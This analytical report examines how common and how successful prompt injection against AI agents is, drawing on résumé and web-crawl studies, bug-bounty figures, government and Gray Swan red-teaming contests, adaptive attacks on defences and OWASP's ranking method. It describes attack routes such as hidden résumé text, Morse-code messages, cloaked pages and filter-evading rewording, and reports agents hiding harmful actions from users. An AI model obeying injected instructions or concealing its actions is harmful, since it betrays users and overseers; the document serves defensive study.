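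Their detector searched for text that software could extract from a PDF but a person could not easily see, such as tiny letters or white text on a white page. It then used a language model to classify whether the hidden text was a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

More than 90% of those contained no instruction. The applicants had hidden extra skills, work experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement, hoping to match more keywords. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as prompt injection. The practice is dishonest, but it does not rely on a model treating text as an instruction, and applicants were doing it in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment.

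The résumés came in two sets. In the newer one, 9.5% of the 993 flagged résumés contained instructions, compared with 4.3% of the 1,037 in the other, which covers a longer period. That gives:

(993 × 0.095) + (1,037 × 0.043) ≈ 139 résumés

About 139 of the 196,682 résumés contained hidden instructions, or roughly 700 per million, which is nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. The comparison is rough because résumés differ from web pages and the two teams used different methods, but the methods alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

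Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% estimate as a lower bound, which is slightly too confident. From checking samples by hand, they estimated that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. Removing those would lower the rate to about 0.9%. They also checked 100 résumés that their two detection methods had passed and found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with up to 3% of the passed résumés containing it. The true share of résumés with hidden text could therefore be from about 0.9% to nearly 4%.

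In the longer set, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share also fell in the newer set, from about 1.5% to 1%, and the estimated number of flagged résumés grew only because hireEZ received more résumés. The paper's abstract leaves out these declines and mentions only a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. A legal commentary on Mondaq cites the 1% and adds that "that number is growing".

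These trends cover all hidden text, most of which is keywords. Instructions made up a larger share of the newer set, so they may have become more common even as hidden text declined overall.

All the hidden instructions were requests in ordinary language that anyone could write. Zhang and colleagues found none of the strings of odd characters that researchers generate by computer to exploit a specific model. They did not test whether the instructions changed any hiring decisions, and their data did not record who got an interview.

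### Bug-bounty reports

HackerOne runs a platform through which companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, reports that prompt-injection findings on the platform rose by 540% in a year, while valid reports of AI-related vulnerabilities rose by 210%.

A 540% rise in prompt injection findings means 6.4 times as many, and a 210% rise in AI reports means 3.1 times as many, so prompt injection's share of AI reports roughly doubled. Growing interest in AI bugs in general cannot explain the larger share, although researchers may have turned to prompt injection because companies started paying for it.

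These reports are demonstrations by people with permission to attack. They are evidence that many products have the weakness, but they don't measure how often criminals try to exploit it. Witts nevertheless presents the figure as a sign that attacks on AI products are surging. SonnyLabs' *The 2025 Prompt Injection Threat Landscape* (2025) claims a "540% Surge in Attacks" in its headline, even though its own list of statistics correctly describes the figure as a rise in valid reports.

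### What the counts miss

| Source | Material searched | Result | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, plus targeted searches | 8 pages per million; 15,387 injections in all | Unusual wording, other languages, images, pages behind a login |
| Google | Several monthly editions of Common Crawl | 32% rise in malicious cases in three months | No base count; most social media |
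| Unit 42 | Data from its parent company's security products | Twelve described cases; percentages by intent | No total; no information on success |
| Sewani | Live websites, using four phrases | Ten examples | No rate; anything worded differently |
| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 résumés from one company | 1% with hidden text; about 0.07% with instructions | Other employers' systems; effect on hiring |
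| Witts on HackerOne | Researchers' reports to companies | 540% rise in a year | Attacks by anyone else |

The most serious demonstrations used routes that none of these studies covers. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by email, and GeminiJack could start with a shared document. Only the companies that run email and document-sharing services could count such attempts, and they would have to search customers' private material to do it. Similarly, a chatbot's operator is usually the only one who can count direct injection attempts, because no one else can see what users type into it.

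Searches for known phrases also miss attackers who avoid them. The person who took tokens from Grok's wallet wrote in Morse code on X, so a search of Common Crawl for English phrases would have missed the message both because it was in Morse code and because it was on X. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve an ordinary page to everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler.

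These gaps probably make the recorded attempts look more harmless than the full set. Thieves have good reason to avoid the best-known wording, while pranksters don't and may even want people to notice it. The low number of recorded attempts at data theft is therefore good evidence that crude attempts are rare on public pages, but much weaker evidence that skilled ones are.

### The "340% increase"

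Many articles about prompt injection cite a much steeper trend, a rise of 340% in a single year, but they attribute the figure to different sources.

Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, says that a white paper the Center for Internet Security published in March 2026 documented a rise of about 340% in prompt injection attempts. Kelly says the paper drew on industry data from the last quarter of 2025. But the figure does not appear in the Center's own summary of the paper, the press release promoting it, or Help Net Security's detailed account of its findings.

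It would be strange for the Center for Internet Security to leave a measured 340% rise in attempts out of a press release that warns of a growing threat, since the figure would have supported its judgement much better than the grounds it gave.

Other pages attribute the figure to different sources. AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* credits it to OWASP's "2026 LLM Security Report", a title that matches neither of OWASP's two well-known lists. It also calls prompt injection the fastest-growing type of cyberattack in the world. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* credits the figure to OrcaRouter, which offers its own firewall for agents. Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* presents the figure as one of its own key findings from an analysis of more than 10,000 AI security incidents.

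Four separate studies would be very unlikely to find exactly the same percentage, so most of these pages are probably repeating a number from somewhere else. They also disagree about what increased, since Kelly writes of documented attempts and the other three write of attacks. None gives the number of cases before or after the rise, so readers can't check the percentage from these pages.

Kelly attributes two more statistics to the white paper: that indirect injection accounts for over 80% of documented attempts, and that 67% of successful attacks went unnoticed for more than 72 hours. Neither is in the summary, the press release or Help Net Security's account. The second would be surprising if true, because it requires a collection of successful attacks large enough to analyse, and Wang and colleagues found only two cases of real harm from prompt injection among the 199 public reports they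 selected.

Attempts may still have risen quickly. If Google's 32% rise over three months continued at the same pace for a year, malicious injections on the web would increase by about 200%. But the 340% figure cannot be traced to any measurement, and Kelly presents it as the empirical confirmation of OWASP's decision to rank prompt injection first. A reader who accepted that would think someone had measured a surge in attacks, when the published counts show mostly low-skill attempts and an uncertain rate of growth.

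A World Economic Forum figure of 87% concerns AI vulnerabilities in general, which include many other flaws, so it does not measure how often anyone attempts prompt injection.

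## How often do attacks succeed against current systems?

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a single injected instruction succeeded between 0% and 3.7% of the time, depending on the test. Attackers who try repeatedly succeed more often, and many other models are easier to hijack. Measured success rates also depend on what testers count as an attempt, which attacks they include and whether they leave a product's safeguards on.

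These choices matter a great deal, as the results for one older model show. Several groups tested Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025:

| Test of Opus 4.5 | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Successful attempts out of all attempts | 0.5% |
| Public contest | Scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | Successful attacks | 2.5% |
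| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success on one attempt | 4.7% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser agent, model alone | Successful attacks by an automated attacker | 8.0% |
| Browser agent, with improved safeguards | Successful attacks by an automated attacker | 1.4% |

The first three rows come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The next two come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser figures come from Anthropic. All seven figures can be correct at once, even though someone who saw only the 0.5% would judge the same model very differently from someone who saw only the 63%.

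### Government tests of agent hijacking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, calls indirect prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking." It first published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. The model it tested is long out of date, but the experiment separates the causes of a high or low success rate unusually well.

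CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testbed from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. In each test, a user gives an agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing an instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

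The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for the same model using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on others. Their best attack worked 81% of the time on the held-out tasks, so anyone relying on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the model's weakness. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which suggests that a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

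CAISI also measured the success rates of five attacker tasks separately. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to a long sequence in which the agent emails out the user's largest files, deletes the originals and sends a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, but this gives every task the same weight, and some succeeded much more often than others. Downloading and running a malicious program had a high success rate, and it is one of the most damaging things an agent can do because it can give the attacker control of the computer.

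CAISI later compared Chinese and American models and concluded in its key findings that DeepSeek's models were "far more susceptible to agent hijacking attacks" than leading US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the comparison covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It also reports that the DeepSeek models complied with 95–100% of harmful requests and the US models with 5–12%. Those percentages are for jailbreaks, so they do not measure how often a hidden instruction in an email would work.

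CAISI's subsequent evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, focused on the model's abilities in hacking, programming, science and mathematics. In the Gray Swan contest, which did test resistance to injection, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model's country of origin is at best a rough guide to how well it resists attacks.

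### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The UK government's AISI sponsored Gray Swan's contest and helped design the scenarios, and the US government's CAISI contributed to the analysis. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents built on 13 models. The agents used online tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

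An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid this from the user in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because people usually read an agent's answer and not the long log of its actions. The published rates are therefore lower than they would be if only the action counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the rate for the action alone works out to roughly 2%, four times the published figure.

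Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But participants could test an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Because the 3.2% rate includes all the failures on the way to a working attack, the 12.8% rate is closer to the success rate of attacks that someone thought good enough to use.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with online tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. This order did not hold for every model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often when it operated a computer, at 16.2% of attempts.

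More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, higher scores on a difficult science test went with slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar science scores but very different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's general ability. Among Anthropic's models, though, the larger ones resisted attacks better.

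After the contest, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attack that works on the best model may therefore also work on most of the others.

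CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. This matters to anyone hoping for a guarantee that a model will resist every attack, but it is little help in estimating how often attacks succeed, because even a very resistant model is likely to fail at least once when it faces thousands of attempts, as each model did here.

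### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers often test a new defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study that the NCSC cites, examined how much those tests can miss. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

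In their automated attacks, a program generates several versions of an attack, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers chose a method to suit each defence and ran it with plenty of computing power.

Two of the defences used extra prompting to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that Meta had trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% for known attacks to 96% for adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters that screen text for attacks. They beat three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, partly by wording the instructions to look like ordinary office procedures.

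Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model still tries to take the same action, the instruction probably came from the outside data. The automated attack got past MELON 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as beaten if any participant managed it, so the 100% measures what a large group can eventually find and is not comparable with the 0.5% of single attempts that beat Opus 4.5.

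These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. When they attacked the filters, for example, they could see how confident each filter was that a text was malicious, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their results undermine the use of a low success rate for old attacks as evidence that a defence will withstand new ones.

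### How much persistence helps

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cutting the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.2% reduces the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from about 63% to 18%, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 86%. An attacker needs roughly 0.69 ÷ p attempts for an even chance of success, where p is the success rate per attempt. That is about 69 attempts at 1% and 350 at 0.2%. A defence that makes each attempt five times less likely to work therefore forces the attacker to make about five times as many attempts, which may be laborious for a person but easy for a program.

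Several tests measured repeated attempts directly, so the formula can be checked against their results. The February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's results for an agent that operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The figures for Opus 5 come from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

| Test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
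|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, most likely because the one-attempt rates are averages over tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per attempt in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. But the attacker succeeds 87% of the time in the easier half and never in the other, so the true figure is about 43% and could not exceed 50% with any number of attempts.

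The formula can also underestimate an attacker who learns from failures, because it treats attempts as independent and assumes that the hundredth is no better than the first. The rise in CAISI's attack success rate from 11% to 81% came from better attacks, not from repeating the same ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an attack emailed to a thousand inboxes. If the attack has a 1% chance of working against each assistant and the outcomes are independent, the sender can expect about ten successes and is almost certain to get at least one. But if every recipient uses the same assistant, the attack may work on nearly all of them or on none. The expected number is still ten, but it comes from a 1% chance of a thousand successes. Incident counts would then look reassuring for a long time before the first success.

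### What developers report for their newest models

Anthropic has published prompt injection results for agents working in four settings, which it calls surfaces: coding, tool use, graphical computer use and web browsing. Success rates can differ widely between them. In tests of Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment over 200 attempts. With the same number of attempts at the graphical interface, an attacker got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and still 57.1% of the time with them.

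Later models did much better. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, when the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. These results are from June. The table below gives the results from Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts that Anthropic published when it released Opus 5 in July.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
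|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

In a separate test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards. The older figure of 11 successes in 129 scenarios is 8.5%, so the 3.7% is probably a share of attempts rather than scenarios. The Decoder notes that Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 on the browser test, at 0.93%, although it was almost three times as vulnerable on Gray Swan's benchmark. A company choosing a model for a browser agent could choose wrongly if it looked only at the general score.

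The browser result of zero in 129 scenarios depended on Anthropic's auto mode. One layer scans whatever the model reads for injected instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before they happen. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. But Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not stop their attacks, because text that gets past one filter can also get past the next. Anthropic's second layer examines actions instead of incoming text, which should make the two less likely to fail together, but the 1% figure still assumes that they fail independently.

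Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, matched or beat Fable 5 on every injection test. It also set Anthropic's best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, which Anthropic describes as 37 scenarios involving harm that is hard to undo, such as stolen data and unintended payments. The Space Lab mentions 28 scenarios in its description of the Opus 5 comparison, so scores from the two releases may not be directly comparable. The tests of Fable 5.1 used the product's normal setup, in which the older Opus 4.8 can answer requests that a safety classifier blocks, so some of the results may partly reflect Opus 4.8.

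Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported there, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant overall. But it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the comparison, so a model can become more resistant to injected instructions while becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests from its users.

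The cheaper Haiku 5.5 was about as resistant to prompt injection as Anthropic's larger models in adaptive tests of coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly when it operated a graphical interface, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Companies tend to use small models for quick, repetitive work such as sorting messages, which exposes them to a lot of text from strangers.

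None of these figures can be used to estimate how often attacks succeed against Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are all newer than the models tested. Resistance can change a lot between versions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to the benchmark. Its scenarios draw on attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, and Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models to help them make those models more robust. If a developer trains on those attacks, its next model should score better on similar ones, even if it improves less against new ones. This is less of a concern with Anthropic's adaptive tests, because the attacker keeps changing the text, but Anthropic runs many of those tests itself.

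### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory tests give the attacker several advantages. Participants in Gray Swan's contest could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a stranger who plants text on a web page knows neither. Most of the tests also ran without some of the safeguards that customers have, and in all of them the agent was certain to encounter the attack. The crude instructions that people actually put on web pages succeeded much less often, in 1.6% of trials.

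For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an "upper bound" on the vulnerability of agents in a single exchange. The bound holds for an average attempt by an average participant, but a skilled attacker could exceed it because the rates include all the failed experiments by beginners. The rates also leave out attacks that develop over several exchanges, and harmful actions that the agent failed to hide, such as stealing a file, which do damage even if the user finds out afterwards.

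Attackers can also test in private, since anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant and send emails to their own inbox until an attack works. At a success rate of 0.5%, that takes 200 attempts on average. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker with an overall success rate of 0.5% may therefore send the victim only one malicious email, with roughly even odds of success. Adnan Khan rehearsed an attack in a similar way on a copy of Cline's repository.

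Rehearsal does not guarantee success. In 24 of the 37 scenarios, nobody in the contest beat Opus 4.5, however many times they tried. The provider may notice an account that keeps sending itself malicious emails, and the attacker's copy may differ from the victim's system in its permissions, stored data or safeguards. But when thousands of companies use a product with the same settings, the success rate per attempt is likely to understate the danger from an attacker willing to prepare, though it is likely to overstate the danger from random text on the web.

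## Why is it ranked first when few incidents are recorded?

OWASP ranks prompt injection first because practitioners voted it first, and their votes count three times as much as recorded incidents. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. That is probably true of some companies, but there is at least as much evidence that the databases are poor at recording prompt injection and that few criminals have seriously tried it.

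### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions of the list relied on votes alone. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP then built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, were too vague.

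OWASP gave 75% of the weight in its ranking to a vote by hundreds of practitioners on which risks matter most, and 25% to recorded incidents. The project leads, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), explained that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work.

| Entry | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Votes and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
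| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both supported a higher place |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

Many of the records are not incidents in the usual sense. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so EchoLeak has an entry despite having no known victim. The harm database covers events in which something went wrong, often without an attacker.

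### What the weights leave open

The 75/25 split does not determine the order by itself, because the result depends on what OWASP multiplied by those weights. Suppose it had averaged each entry's two ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, so its average would be at least:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure had about the same rank on both measures. If that rank was second or third, averaging the two ranks would have put it first, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP therefore probably combined something other than ranks.

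Averaging scores could have kept prompt injection first. To take invented numbers, suppose prompt injection scored 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while disclosure scored 65 and 100:

- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 5 = 76.25
- Disclosure: 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 100 = 73.75

If disclosure had scored 70 in the vote instead of 65, it would have ranked first with an overall score of 77.5. Under a method like this, prompt injection's rank depends on the size of its lead in the vote.

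The published accounts differ on whether the project leads also used their own judgement, and neither gives the formula for combining votes and incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between the two determines every place on the list, in which case the ranking would be the same even if OWASP's explanation for the low incident count were wrong. Invicti describes that explanation as the main reason prompt injection stayed on top. If so, OWASP set aside part of its incident data because of a theory that itself needs evidence.

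### Several explanations for one low number

A case enters the record as prompt injection only after several things have happened:

recorded cases = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share published × share filed as prompt injection

Two situations can produce the same number of recorded incidents even if one has ten times as many successful attacks. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If victims notice 20 of those and publish five, and a database lists two of the five as prompt injection, the record contains two cases. It would also contain two cases if attackers made 200 attempts, ten succeeded, victims noticed five and published four, and the database listed two of the four.

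Each explanation below predicts something besides a low count, which makes it possible to test.

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many serious attempts, and more losses where safeguards are weak |
| Databases file attacks under their consequences | Many more cases when analysts sort by cause |
| Victims do not notice or disclose attacks | Known cases mostly from places the public can see |
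| Flaws do not receive CVE numbers | Many private reports but few public records |
| Few attackers try | Few attempts, most of them crude |
| Experts overrate a familiar danger | Lower rankings from people outside the field |

The last explanation accounts for the high ranking, and the others for the low count. Several could be true at once.

### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded incidents to a "defense effect". According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP believes that companies' defenses prevent most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and be recorded, which makes the danger seem smaller than it is. Similarly, measles is rare where most children are vaccinated, but that doesn't mean the vaccine is unnecessary. Doctors can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and a rough version of that comparison is possible for prompt injection.

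The Grok wallet theft fits OWASP's explanation well, because it happened only after Bankr's developers had dropped a rule that would have blocked it. Defences also stopped three of the five documented attempts that failed. A Brazilian court's AI tool flagged two petitions, and security software blocked the planted AGENTS.md file. Of the other two, the Amazon Q attempt failed because the code in the extension had a syntax error, and the Connecticut attempt failed because the court did not use AI.

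Strong defences cannot be the only reason for the low number of recorded incidents, because the number was already low before the best defences existed. In results published in January 2025, government testers hijacked a leading model 81% of the time, yet the record from that period contains few victims. Companies had fewer agents in use then, which may explain part of this. Researchers have also repeatedly hijacked products on the market, and criminals with the same skills could presumably have done so too.

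Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the models' own defences should be stopping a shrinking share of attacks, and defences outside the model would have to explain the low number of recorded incidents.

Limits on what an agent can reach may be one reason few incidents are recorded. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach one record and not the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Such an attack succeeds but does too little damage for anyone to publish it. If defences explain the low count, limited access is a more plausible reason than filters that catch nearly everything, since researchers have repeatedly beaten filters. Attacks limited in this way would also leave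 traces in companies' logs, which outsiders rarely see.

Some explanations of the low count go further than OWASP's evidence supports. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) attributes the near-absence of prompt injection from public databases to companies' extensive preventive filters, and Invicti treats the low count as a measure of defensive spending. But the count would be just as low if nobody had attacked. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how many serious attacks the filters block, and those figures would have to come from the companies that run them.

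### Attacks filed under their consequences

OWASP's diagram suggests how prompt injections could be recorded under other categories. Eric (2026) explains in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that it arranges the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system: prompt injection, supply-chain compromise and poisoned data or models. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency. The centre contains the harms, which DCOD lists as disclosure of confidential data, excessive resource consumption and misinformation.

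A single attack can pass through all three rings. EchoLeak began as a prompt injection and would have ended as a disclosure of confidential data. If it had to go in one category, either would be reasonable.

Wang and colleagues' collection includes 76 prompt injections that researchers demonstrated on marketed products. Of these, 44 made the agent disclose data and 27 made it change a system without authorisation. An analyst who sorted the same attacks by consequence could therefore move between 44 and 71 of them into disclosure or excessive agency, depending on how far the two groups overlap. If they do not overlap at all, only five would remain in the prompt injection category.

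The incident ranking partly fits this explanation, since disclosure and misinformation, both in the central ring, ranked high on incidents. But unbounded consumption is also in that ring, and voters raised its rank.

Recording prompt injections under their consequences instead of their cause may have lowered their place in OWASP's incident ranking, but it cannot explain why so few public reports of harm involve them. Wang and colleagues sorted their cases by cause, which should have caught any prompt injections recorded this way, and still found only two among 72 reports of real harm.

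OWASP's quarterly round-ups of exploits avoid the problem by giving each case several codes. According to the website Claw Times, the round-up for the first quarter of 2026 covers eight incidents. In one, attackers used Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. OWASP filed the case under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse.

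Leaving out prompt injection makes sense because the attackers used the model as a tool rather than hijacking someone else's application. But if they first had to jailbreak Claude, that step would count as prompt injection under OWASP's definition, which includes jailbreaks. The round-ups can show how OWASP classifies an attack, but eight selected cases are weak evidence of how common each type is.

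### Flaws that never reach a public database

Attention to a risk can raise its count, not only lower it through the defence effect. When broken authentication rose in the data behind OWASP's 2013 list of web application risks, OWASP thought this was probably because the area was "being looked at harder", not because the problem had become more common.

Both effects are possible because the 2026 data mix records of harm with records of known flaws. Attention from defenders should reduce the number of successful attacks, and so the number of harms, while attention from testers should increase the number of known flaws. Testers have given prompt injection plenty of attention, and valid reports of it on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne rose by 540% in a year. If those reports reached vulnerability databases, prompt injection should have ranked high in the vulnerability records that OWASP used.

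Most prompt injections probably never appear in the vulnerability databases, because many, especially those in hosted services, never receive a CVE number. OWASP's classifiers read the records themselves, so they could have recognised a prompt injection filed under another code, but they could not find one that had no record. Missing CVE numbers explain the low count in these databases better than good defences do.

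The choice of what to count also matters. In the data for OWASP's older list for web applications, automated tools reported every instance of a flaw, while human testers usually reported one finding with a few examples. Adding the two together gave misleading totals, according to OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data*, so OWASP instead counted the share of tested applications that had the flaw at least once. The current web list draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan.

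The AI list has no comparable set of tested applications, and incident counts cannot measure what share of applications has a weakness. If OWASP could measure that share, prompt injection would probably rank very high, because contestants in Gray Swan's competition successfully attacked every model.

Miessler, who has led OWASP projects, is sceptical of the data behind the organisation's lists in general. He argues that each vendor's business and training heavily skew the datasets it submits, so careful arithmetic cannot make the results scientific. The 2026 incidents came from public databases, which avoids that bias but introduces another, because software makers often decide which of their own flaws to publish.

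### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident database depend largely on events that have already become public, which favours failures people can see. A customer can post a screenshot of a chatbot's false answer, which may help explain why misinformation ranks so high on incidents. An assistant can send out a file without the employee using it seeing anything to report.

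The successful prompt injections on record follow this pattern. The recruitment startup's bot posted its replies on Twitter, and users shared Bing Chat's hidden instructions online. Cline's altered release was in a public software library, and the Grok transfer appeared on a public blockchain. Of the five failed attempts, three were in court filings and one was in a public release of Amazon's software. Only the planted AGENTS.md file was found on a private computer, and the company that reported it sells the product that caught it.

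This record is consistent with attacks on private systems usually going unnoticed or unreported, but it doesn't prove that they do, because public systems are also the easiest for strangers to attack. Other evidence also suggests that attacks go unnoticed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action in Gray Swan's contest, it hid the action from the user about half the time. ENISA's incident data rarely include the method of entry, so they could also contain some unrecognised prompt injections.

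New European rules may improve reporting a little. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A firm that gives its own agent too many permissions may therefore have nothing to report. The warnings also go to the authorities, so they will not automatically add cases to the public databases that OWASP used.

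### How many attackers are trying?

The simplest explanation for the small number of recorded incidents is that few criminals have tried prompt injection. Searches of public web pages have found thousands of injected instructions, but only a handful were meant to steal data, and most were crude. Criminals can still break in with phishing and ordinary software flaws, which they already know how to use. Someone who has a working stolen password has little reason to try an attack that succeeds once in 200 attempts.

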